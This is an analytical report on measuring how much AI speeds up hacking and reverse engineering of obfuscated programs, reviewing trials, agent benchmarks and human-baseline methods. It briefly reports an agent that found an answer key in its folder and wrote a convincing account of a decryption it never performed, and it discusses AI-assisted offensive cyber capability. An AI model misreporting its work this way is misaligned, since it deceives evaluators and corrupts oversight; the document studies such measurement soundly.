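A randomized trial can measure a speed-up more directly, and AISI commissioned one from RAND, a research organization. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants included novices and people with technical skills, but the trial was not aimed at expert hackers.

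The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Reverse engineering was not a separate category, although finding a vulnerability can require it.

The researchers arranged the challenges into three attack chains, each leading from first steps to a completed attack. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and the effects on completion were generally not significant.

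Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was significant. Both figures leave out everyone who failed, which causes the same problem as in the obfuscation experiments. Random assignment made the groups with and without AI similar at the start, but those who finished may differ. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, they would have raised the AI group's average time, and the 2.2 figure would understate the benefit.

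Refusals slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-up messages. A model with fewer restrictions might have produced a larger speed-up.

Aguirre and colleagues cautiously suggest that novices gain more from AI than skilled people do, but results from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Mitchell, the article's author, writes that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time, and that the gain reached 4.1 times among elite teams. Less skilled teams did worse with AI.

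The two results are hard to compare. RAND's participants mostly asked a chatbot for help, while the contest teams used agents, which may be more useful to people who know how to direct them. The contest also did not assign AI at random, so the elite teams that used agents may have been stronger to begin with. RAND's design is better for measuring the effect of AI, but its estimates are too imprecise to show who gains more.

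### The same challenges without a human hacker

RAND soon tested agents on the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained almost no hacking knowledge, though a person occasionally had to step in when a process hung.

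The human participants had eight hours and usually failed the harder challenges. If someone spent all eight hours on one challenge without solving it, the agent was at least eight times as fast as that person. For people who gave up early or divided their time between challenges, the minimum speedup is much lower. The participants were also novices and technical users, and an expert might have solved the same challenges quickly.

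The agents' times also need some caution, because in one case a model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the target system. A fair timing would have required restoring the system before each run.

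## AI systems on obfuscated programs

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria and colleagues found that the best AI agents were several times as fast as people on unprotected programs. They did not test obfuscated programs, where AI would keep the same lead only if obfuscation slowed it as much as it slows people.

### Two multipliers

Suppose a person needs H minutes to analyze a plain program and an AI system needs A, so the speed-up is H/A. If obfuscation multiplies the human time by h and the AI time by a, the speed-up on the protected program is

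(h × H) / (a × A) = (H / A) × (h / a)

The human multiplier h is the potency plus 1. In the table, h is 6 and all the times are invented.

| Program | Person | AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
| Protected, a = 2 | 600 minutes | 40 minutes | 15 |
| Protected, a = 12 | 600 minutes | 240 minutes | 2.5 |

The same protection triples AI's speed-up over humans in one case and halves it in the other. A defender whose attackers all use AI should consider only the value of *a*. When *a* is 2, the protection delays those attackers by just 20 minutes, even though the speed-up has risen to 15.

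As with any speed-up, both the person and the AI have to finish to the same standard. If the AI fails, a is unknown.

### Twenty versions of one small program

In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a program that scrambles an eight-character password and compares the result with a stored value. The model could use IDA Pro but could not run the program. The researchers obfuscated the program with Tigress, the tool that Regano and colleagues used, and obtained results for 20 versions, including the unobfuscated original. Their report, *The Cost of Understanding*, gives the time and cost for each version. The table shows eight of them, with a column calculated from the published times.

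| Version | Solved | Minutes | a | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 1.9 | – | $0.43 |
| Arithmetic rewritten as longer formulas | Yes | 2.3 | 1.2 | $0.47 |
| Flattening | Yes | 6.9 | 3.6 | $1.27 |
| Flattening and rewritten arithmetic | Yes | 8.1 | 4.2 | $1.47 |
| Hidden constants | Yes | 9.6 | 5.0 | $1.65 |
| Virtualization and rewritten arithmetic | Yes | 19.1 | 10.0 | $3.85 |
| Virtualization | Yes | 25.5 | 13.3 | $6.00 |
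| Virtualization applied twice | No | Stopped | Unknown | Over $6 |

Opus 4.6 solved 8 of the 20 versions and none of the seven with the heaviest combinations. A second copy of the model supervised the work and stopped runs it classified as stuck, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

These multipliers are rough because each comes from a single run. Virtualization alone took longer than virtualization with rewritten arithmetic, probably by chance. The settings matter as much as the technique. With Tigress's most aggressive options, flattening and rewritten arithmetic together took 35 minutes, about 23 times as long as the plain program in that round.

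The program's small size inflates the multipliers, as it did when students attacked merged variables. Virtualization added 23.5 minutes to a two-minute task. If it added the same amount to a two-hour analysis, the multiplier a would be 1.2 instead of 13.3.

Elastic Security Labs timed no people, so the results give a for one model and one program but say nothing about h/a.

### Larger programs that no model had seen

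In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 19 private programs averaging about 17,000 lines. Experts wrote the programs from scratch so that they could not be in any model's training data. The researchers protected 16 of them in eight ways. The agents had a decompiler and a debugger, and could run the programs. They could earn up to six points per program for tasks such as decoding a secret file format or cleaning up after simulated malware.

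The table compares versions compiled with the same settings. The last column gives the published increase in cost per point, which includes unprotected programs compiled with a wider range of settings.

| Model | Points, unprotected | Points, protected | Increase in cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | 15.3 times |

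Only the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes close to measuring a, in money instead of minutes, because its score hardly changed. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $3,700 on the protected programs and roughly the same on the unprotected ones, but it earned 35 points on the protected programs compared with about 530 on the unprotected ones. Its cost per point rose because of this drop in success, so the increase does not show how much a successful analysis would have cost.

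The scores also exclude runs that a model refused. GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 88 of the 128 protected versions, although it refused unprotected versions about as often.

In a separate test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran without safeguards or a spending limit. GPT-6 Astra earned all six points in 89% of attempts on unprotected programs and 87% on protected ones. The rates were 85% and 78% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 64% and 47% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

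Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from medium to its highest increased its rate of full solutions across all the programs from 6% to 56%. Vals AI, which publishes results for the benchmark, notes that spending more on a program does not raise the score, but this compares different programs, and agents spend the most on the ones they find hardest.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models on 88 competition puzzles and found that extra budget or reasoning effort turned few failures into successes. Agents mostly got stuck on understanding what the code did. If a model stays stuck there however much time it has, *a* has no finite value for that model.

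### Is obfuscation still a hurdle?

Radey, West and Fawaz wrote in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (April 2026) that obfuscation "remains a hurdle" for agents. Their main evidence is an earlier finding that flattening and false branches each cut a decompilation model's success by more than 70%. This result is a poor guide to what agents can do because an agent, unlike such a model, can write scripts, test guesses and try another approach.

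Later results support a weaker version of the claim. Protection still defeated most of the models that Spence and colleagues tested under ordinary conditions, but it mainly added expense for GPT-6 Astra. The protections in that study mostly encrypted the program and interfered with debuggers. Virtualization covered the code that unlocks a program, not the program's own logic. GPT-6 Astra's results therefore do not show how it would handle the double virtualization that stopped Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so Opus 4.6's failure is not evidence of a current limit either.

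An agent's success also depends on what it is allowed to do. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five chat models on finding traces of an attack, such as web addresses, in obfuscated code. Renaming, dead code and flattening had little effect on most of them, but simple encryption stopped them completely, even when the key was in the code. The agents that Spence and colleagues tested could run programs and write their own tools, and the best coped with much stronger encryption.

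### Obstacles for people and obstacles for agents

Removing names from a program may slow people more than it slows the best AI agents. Renaming made students take about 2.6 times as long to answer questions about Java programs. When Spence and colleagues removed names from unprotected binaries, the four weakest models lost 50% to 71% of their points, but GPT-6 Astra lost none. They do not report whether its costs rose. If its costs did not rise much, h/a for this technique would be above 1 and AI's lead would grow.

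Breaking the decompiler could have a similar effect. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 24 competition puzzles from 2025. Claude Code solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one, and Codex solved 14 either way. Agents can read long stretches of assembly language without tiring, while people depend heavily on decompiled code.

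Agents and people also found different puzzles hard. Only 2.1% of competing teams solved one puzzle with complicated control flow, but every agent solved it in 7 to 32 minutes. Codex failed on another puzzle that 36% of teams had solved. The puzzles were different programs with different protections, so the times cannot be used to calculate *a*.

False leads may slow AI agents more than people. Elastic Security Labs hid a password check inside a working encryption program, and Opus 4.6 failed to find it even after the researchers told it that something was hidden. The researchers believe a skilled person would find it in less than five minutes, but they did not test this.

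Protections aimed at AI can be cheap to apply. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes one that costs an average of $1.94 per program.

Agents often avoid a protection instead of undoing it, as the professionals in the ASPIRE study sometimes did. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes agents that took about 45 minutes on average to recover hidden text from protected programs. The agents ran or copied the parts they needed and never removed a protection. Quarkslab, which designs protections, concludes that obfuscation still multiplies an attacker's effort, but it gives no average time for unprotected versions for comparison.

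Some of the agents' successes were not genuine. One agent found the answer key in its working folder and wrote a convincing account of a decryption it had never performed. Researchers who time agents therefore have to check how the agents got each answer, or the measured times may be far too low.

### Students and small models on the same functions

Le and colleagues gave seven small language models the 20 short functions that Nguyen and colleagues had given to students. The table shows the share of correct answers for the students and the two best models.

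| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% | 34% |
| Altered control flow | 34% | 57% | 38% |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 31% | 56% | 33% |

Misleading names hurt both models much more than they hurt the students. Otherwise, the declines were broadly similar.

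On a separate set of functions, the models used about 7% more reasoning text to reach correct answers with altered control flow than with plain code. The students took about 40% longer. If reasoning length stands in for time, h/a is roughly 1.4/1.07, or 1.3. This estimate is rough because the functions differed and the students' times include wrong answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than current agents.

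### An expert's estimate in place of a measurement

In *ReSMT*, Somech and Katz (2025) tested their own tool and GPT-5.1 on six increasingly obfuscated versions of a function that checks a secret number. Their tool turns a program into logical formulas and solves them. They also compared AI with people, but the human times are estimates of how long an expert with about four years' experience would need.

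| Instructions in the function | GPT-5.1 | Estimated time for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (plain) | Seconds | Seconds |
| 10 | Seconds | Seconds |
| 59 | About 1 minute | About an hour |
| 167 | 1–2 minutes | A few hours |
| 3,219 | Failed | A few hours |
| 7,680 | Failed | Hours to a day |

An hour against a minute suggests a speed-up of 60, but the human timing is too vague to support that number. The table gives "seconds" for the plain function, while the text gives a couple of minutes. For the third version, h is 120 if the plain function takes 30 seconds and 30 if it takes two minutes.

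The task is also a weak test of reverse engineering. The secret number is 3 and every version keeps the same logic, so anyone who ran the program and guessed upward from 0 would find it on the fourth attempt. GPT-5.1 failed on the two longest versions, but the results cannot show how obfuscation changes AI's lead over people.

### The experiment that would measure both

To measure h and a together, researchers need four conditions:

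| | Plain program | Obfuscated program |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | H | h × H |
| With AI | A | a × A |

Each participant would analyze four different programs, one in each condition, because they would remember a program they had already analyzed. The researchers would rotate the programs so that each appears equally often in every condition. They would also need a common standard for what counts as a finished analysis and time limits long enough for most people to succeed.

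"With AI" can mean a person with an assistant or an agent working alone, and the value of *a* may differ between the two. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers could run it several times on both versions of every program.

The experiment would have to be large, because h/a combines four averages. If each average is uncertain by about 20% and the errors are independent, h/a is uncertain by about 40%. A true value of 1.3 would then be hard to distinguish from 1.

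No published experiment appears to have timed people with and without AI on both plain and obfuscated programs. Basque and colleagues timed people with and without AI, but only on plain programs. Regano and colleagues timed people on obfuscated programs but banned AI tools. Le and colleagues came closest by testing students and AI models on plain and obfuscated versions of the same functions, but they compared accuracy instead of time.

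Taking h from one study and a from another does not work, because both depend on the program and the strength of the protection. Spence and colleagues already have agents' results for plain and protected versions of 16 programs. Timing experienced analysts on even a few of these would supply the missing human data, although programs of 17,000 lines could take each analyst days or weeks.

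## What makes a human time a usable baseline

Timing experienced analysts on large protected programs takes weeks. Researchers measuring how much AI shortens the work can instead use a human time from an earlier study, but only if that study's participants and task resemble those in the new comparison.

The table lists the main experiments with people, roughly from shortest to longest time limit. Program sizes are in lines of source code.

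| Study | Participants | Program | Protection | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regano and colleagues | 152 students | C source, 255–1,024 lines | Flattening, one or two variants | 70 minutes per program | Success fell from 74% to 49% with both variants |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 students | JavaScript and Python functions, under 15 lines | New names, altered control flow | 75 minutes for 12 functions | 40% correct on plain code, 31% with both changes |
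| Hänsch and colleagues | 66 students | Decompiled Java, 1,030 and 1,215 lines | Two methods, tested separately | 90 minutes | Both made code harder to understand |
| Viticchié and colleagues (2016) | 15 students | C source, 62 and 238 lines | Merged variables | About 105 minutes per program | Average times rose 3.2-fold and 8.7-fold |
| Ceccato and colleagues (Java) | 74 students | Decompiled Java, 1,030 and 1,215 lines | Renaming or opaque predicates | 2 hours per program | Renaming cut successful attacks from over 80% to 40–60% |
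| Viticchié and colleagues (2019) | 87 students | C source, 1,873 lines | Code moved to a server | 2 hours | Success fell from 89% to 67% or 52% |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | 12 professionals | One small binary | None | 2 hours | 4 found the flaw |
| Sutherland and colleagues | 10, including students | Binaries, 6–665 lines | None | 5 hours | More expertise, more correct answers |
| Mantovani and colleagues | 72 students and competition players | Disassembly, 146 and 207 lines | None | None stated | Experts averaged 92 minutes, novices 340 |
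| Basque and colleagues | 48 experts and novices | Binaries, 400–500 lines | None | None | Novices earned more points per minute with a model |
| Ceccato and colleagues (ASPIRE) | Three professional teams | Binaries, 6,487–338,103 lines | Three to six types each | 30 days | Methods recorded, hours not |

Few other experiments exist. De Sutter and colleagues surveyed 571 papers and list 21 in their table of experiments with people, though their overall count is 20. Only five of the 21 describe work that lasted at least a working day. Researchers usually test protections without human subjects. Of 248 papers that implemented a protection for legitimate software, 197 measured its overhead, such as added size or running time, and 15 measured its effect on human analysts.

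Zhang and colleagues started with 19 of the 21 papers and added studies of malware analysis and unprotected binaries, for a total of 36 papers about 31 separate studies. Bachelor's or master's students took part in 13 of the studies. Nine of those 13 used obfuscated programs, and in seven of the nine, the students read source code instead of a binary.

Both reviews count six professionals in the ASPIRE study. A month of full-time work by all six would come to about 1,000 hours, but nobody has published how they divided those hours among the three applications.

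### Students in place of professionals

Ten of the 13 studies that used students recruited them at the researchers' own universities. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the 13 gives a positive reason for choosing students. Some of the researchers argue instead that professionals are hard to recruit and that students are good enough.

Student times may be a usable baseline for comparing two versions of a program. Suppose students need 40 minutes for the plain version and 80 for the obfuscated one, while professionals need 10 and 20. The students take four times as long, but obfuscation doubles the time for both groups, so the potency is 1 for both. Zhang and colleagues cite software engineering experiments from the 1990s to support the idea that a treatment can affect students and professionals equally. In Yakdan's decompiler experiment, more readable output also helped students and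 professionals to a similar degree, although only nine professionals took part.

A hundred students can also give a more reliable comparison than a few professionals, because individual professionals differ widely in speed. Regano and colleagues add that attackers need to understand only a small part of a large application, about as long as the programs in their experiment. They concede that their results do not cover the effort of finding that part.

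The argument does not extend to absolute times, which depend on the participants' expertise. The novices in the study by Mantovani and colleagues took 3.7 times as long as the experts. If an agent solved the same two programs in 10 minutes, it would be 34 times as fast as the novices and 9 times as fast as the experts.

Zhang and colleagues identify six kinds of knowledge that professionals have and students may lack: reading low-level code, recognizing protections, knowing the type of application, using the tools, planning an attack, and knowing the system the program runs on. They illustrate the first with a line that chooses the next block in a flattened program:

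```c
// source code
state = (value == 0 ? 9 : 4);

// decompiled
state = (ulong)(-(uint)(value == 0) & 5) + 4;
```

Both lines give 9 if `value` is 0 and 4 otherwise. In the second, the comparison produces 1 if `value` is 0 and 0 otherwise. Negating 1 as an unsigned number sets every bit, so the `&` leaves 5 unchanged, and adding 4 gives 9. Negating 0 leaves 0, and adding 4 gives 4. An experienced reverse engineer reads this fluently, so a student who needs a minute to work out each of 30 such lines takes nearly half an hour longer.

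This example also shows why potency may differ between students and professionals. Flattening would slow the student more, because it fills the program with expressions that only the professional recognizes. But Hänsch and colleagues found that programming experience helped less on obfuscated code, which suggests the opposite effect. For example, if an expert goes from 10 minutes to 30 and a student from 40 to 80, the potency is 2 for the expert and 1 for the student. Student experiments could overstate or understate the potency for professionals, depending on the protection.

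Researchers can reduce this risk by making expertise matter less. They hand out source code, choose short programs, apply one simple protection and require a tool that everyone knows. Zhang and colleagues point out that these choices make it easier to generalize the results from students to professionals, but harder to generalize them from the experiment to a real attack. De Sutter and colleagues consider it an open question whether we can learn anything about real attacks from such results.

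Student experiments are good evidence that a protection causes some delay, and reasonable evidence about which of two similar protections causes more. But they are poor evidence of how many hours a professional would need, which is the number needed to calculate a speed-up.

### Four years of experiments in Ghent

Zhang and colleagues trained students to bring their skills closer to those of professionals. Between 2021 and 2024 they ran experiments in a master's course at Ghent University with 30 to 54 students a year. The students spent weeks practicing with disassemblers, debuggers and the obfuscator Tigress, then received real binaries, many of them with advanced protections.

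A full attack would not have fit into a three-to-four-hour session, so the researchers isolated single steps. In one task, students received a disassembler database with the important parts labeled and an explanation of how a license checker worked. They only had to tell the license checker's real checks from decoys. From 2022, the researchers planned a first round to measure each student's skill and a second with stronger and weaker students spread evenly across the versions.

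Even so, their paper reports no potency for any of the protections. In 2021, 17 students registered and seven dropped out, and some participants complained that the recording software slowed their computers. The license checker used in 2022 was too complex for the session. Most students also failed to solve a simpler one in 2023, and the researchers discovered during the experiment that the compiler had copied its ten checks into 38 places. In 2024 they tested the tasks on their own research group, but its members were so much better at bit manipulation than the students that the trial did not show how hard the tasks would be for the students. The researchers conclude that a small change can turn a task that is too easy into one that is impossible.

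This affects which potencies get published. Regano and colleagues inspected programs with various protections and discarded those that looked too hard for their students. That was sensible, because little can be learned from an experiment in which everybody fails. As a result, though, potencies from student experiments come mostly from protections that students can defeat in an hour or two, so their average would probably understate the strength of commercial protection.

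Researchers in Ghent developed a more reliable way to time participants than asking them how long they took. One program records screenshots, keystrokes and mouse clicks, whatever tool the participant uses, and another uses these recordings to work out which function was on the screen. Researchers can then subtract the time spent on setup problems and on steps they are not studying.

The students in 2023 also used Ghidra, without the blurred display, to analyze the two programs from Mantovani and colleagues. Their times could have shown how much the blurring slows people down, but Zhang and colleagues did not publish them.

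### Counting the failed attempts

Most of the experiments with time limits average only the successful attempts. The arithmetic quiz from Regano and colleagues shows how much this can hide. The student numbers in the table are calculated from the published success rates, and every failed attempt counts as 70 minutes.

| | Smaller blocks | Both variants |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 19 of 25 (76%) | 17 of 52 (33%) |
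| Minutes per successful attempt | 41 | 47 |
| Minutes spent on successes | 779 | 799 |
| Minutes spent on failures | 420 | 2,450 |
| Total minutes | 1,199 | 3,249 |
| Total minutes per success | 63 | 191 |

Students who succeeded took only about 14% longer with both variants, but the labor per success (everyone's working time divided by the number of successes) tripled. An employer who pays for every attempt would care about the labor per success.

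The calculation rests on several assumptions. The 41 minutes is a model's estimate for one group of students, not a plain average. The six extra minutes are the average effect across all three programs, so the effect on the quiz alone may differ. Regano and colleagues write only that failed attempts "mostly lasted" until the limit. If they lasted 50 minutes on average, the labor per success would be 57 and 150 minutes, which still differ by a factor of 2.6.

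The choice of program matters more. The same calculation gives an increase of about 55% for the program that writes numbers as words and 47% for tic-tac-toe. The tripling for the quiz was the largest effect of layering.

Labor per success is also not the time that one persistent person would need, which an experiment that stops at 70 minutes cannot measure.

People who fail a task may have stopped before time ran out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tested members of the public on puzzle games designed for evaluating AI. The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes and the median unsuccessful one 5.9, so many people apparently gave up early. Researchers need to record how long each failed attempt lasted.

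To calculate the time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used 286 of about 460 attempts from its main set of human baselines. It left out failures, attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools, and attempts at tasks it did not need. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of 30 and 120 minutes is 60, while the ordinary average is 75. Leaving out failures and using the geometric mean both make people look faster, so they lower any speed-up calculated from these times.

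*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task in METR's later set of 228. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It is unknown whether such estimates are too high or too low, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that its own expert estimates could be wrong in either direction.

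Even an accurate human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes.

The AI's time should also include failed runs. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs, at 10 minutes per run, needs 20 minutes per success on average. Comparing the 10-minute figure with a human time that includes failures would double the agent's apparent speed-up.

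### When only part of the work gets faster

A speed-up measured on one part of an analysis is larger than the speed-up of the whole if the other parts speed up less. In the study by Basque and colleagues, experts with a language model were up to 2.4 times as fast on functions that implement known algorithms. Suppose such functions take up 20% of a 100-minute analysis, though this share will vary from program to program. If the rest takes as long as before, a 2.4-fold speed-up on these functions shortens the analysis to about 88 minutes, making the whole about 1.13 times as fast.

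| Part of the analysis | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms | 20 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Everything else | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Total | 100 minutes | 88.3 minutes |

The analysis as a whole goes 100/88.3 = 1.13 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

This formula is Amdahl's law. If p is 20%, a model that recognized every known algorithm instantly could not raise the overall speed-up above 1.25. Known algorithms would have to make up 86% of the work for the 2.4-fold gain to halve the total time.

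The remaining 80 minutes might also change. Experts with a model spent at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic as experts without one. If these functions had taken 5 minutes without a model and 15 with one, the total would be 98.3 minutes, eliminating nearly all of the gain.

The same arithmetic applies to potency. If an obfuscation triples the time for a step that makes up 20% of an attack, the potency is 2 for the step but only 0.4 for the attack. Experiments that isolate one step, like those in Ghent, can measure the step's potency precisely. Researchers who want the potency for the whole attack also need to know what share of a real attack's time the step takes and whether attackers can skip it.

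### What to report with a human time

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, already covers much of what a baseline needs. Under this standard, researchers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how well they did and under what conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there was no human baseline, researchers should explain why.

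For reverse engineering, years of experience don't describe participants well enough, since the most experienced analysts in the study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues all failed. A short task that everyone completes first, like the opening round in Ghent, would be a better measure of their skill. The report also has to state whose times enter the baseline. The same agent can have very different speed-ups when compared with a typical participant, the top ten that Doria and colleagues used, or the winning teams that Peters used. Payment matters too. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, while Basque and colleagues paid everyone the same.

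The list of tools should state whether participants had a decompiler, could run the program and could use AI, and if so, which model. Researchers tend to describe the AI more carefully than the people. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) tabulates the models, code formats, test programs and computers in 48 studies but has no column for human participants. Its entry for the study by Basque and colleagues mentions the 153 people who answered a survey but not the 48 people whose analyses the researchers timed.

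A study should report how many people failed and how long each spent on the task, whether they ran out of time or gave up. People and AI must be held to the same standard for success, and the standard should make clear whether a false claim in a write-up counts against them. Both totals should include the time someone spends checking the result. Researchers can shorten that check by choosing a task whose answer a computer can test, such as finding the key that decrypts a file.

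A baseline also needs a date, especially if participants could use AI. Most people who had the chatbots of August 2025 did not solve RAND's harder hacking challenges, but Sperisen and colleagues report that by 2026 people without security expertise could solve them all with a coding agent. Times for people without AI should stay valid longer, but they also change as decompilers improve.

A complete baseline report can be short, as this invented example shows. In March 2026, eight malware analysts with three to ten years of experience, paid their usual rate, had up to six hours to recover an encryption key from a flattened binary. They could use IDA Pro and a debugger but no AI. Six found the key, in 150 minutes on average. One gave up after 200 minutes and another ran out of time at 360. A script checked each key in under a minute. A reader can calculate from these figures that the labor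 per success, including the failed attempts, was 243 minutes, and compare that with the time an agent needs for the same binary, including its failed runs.
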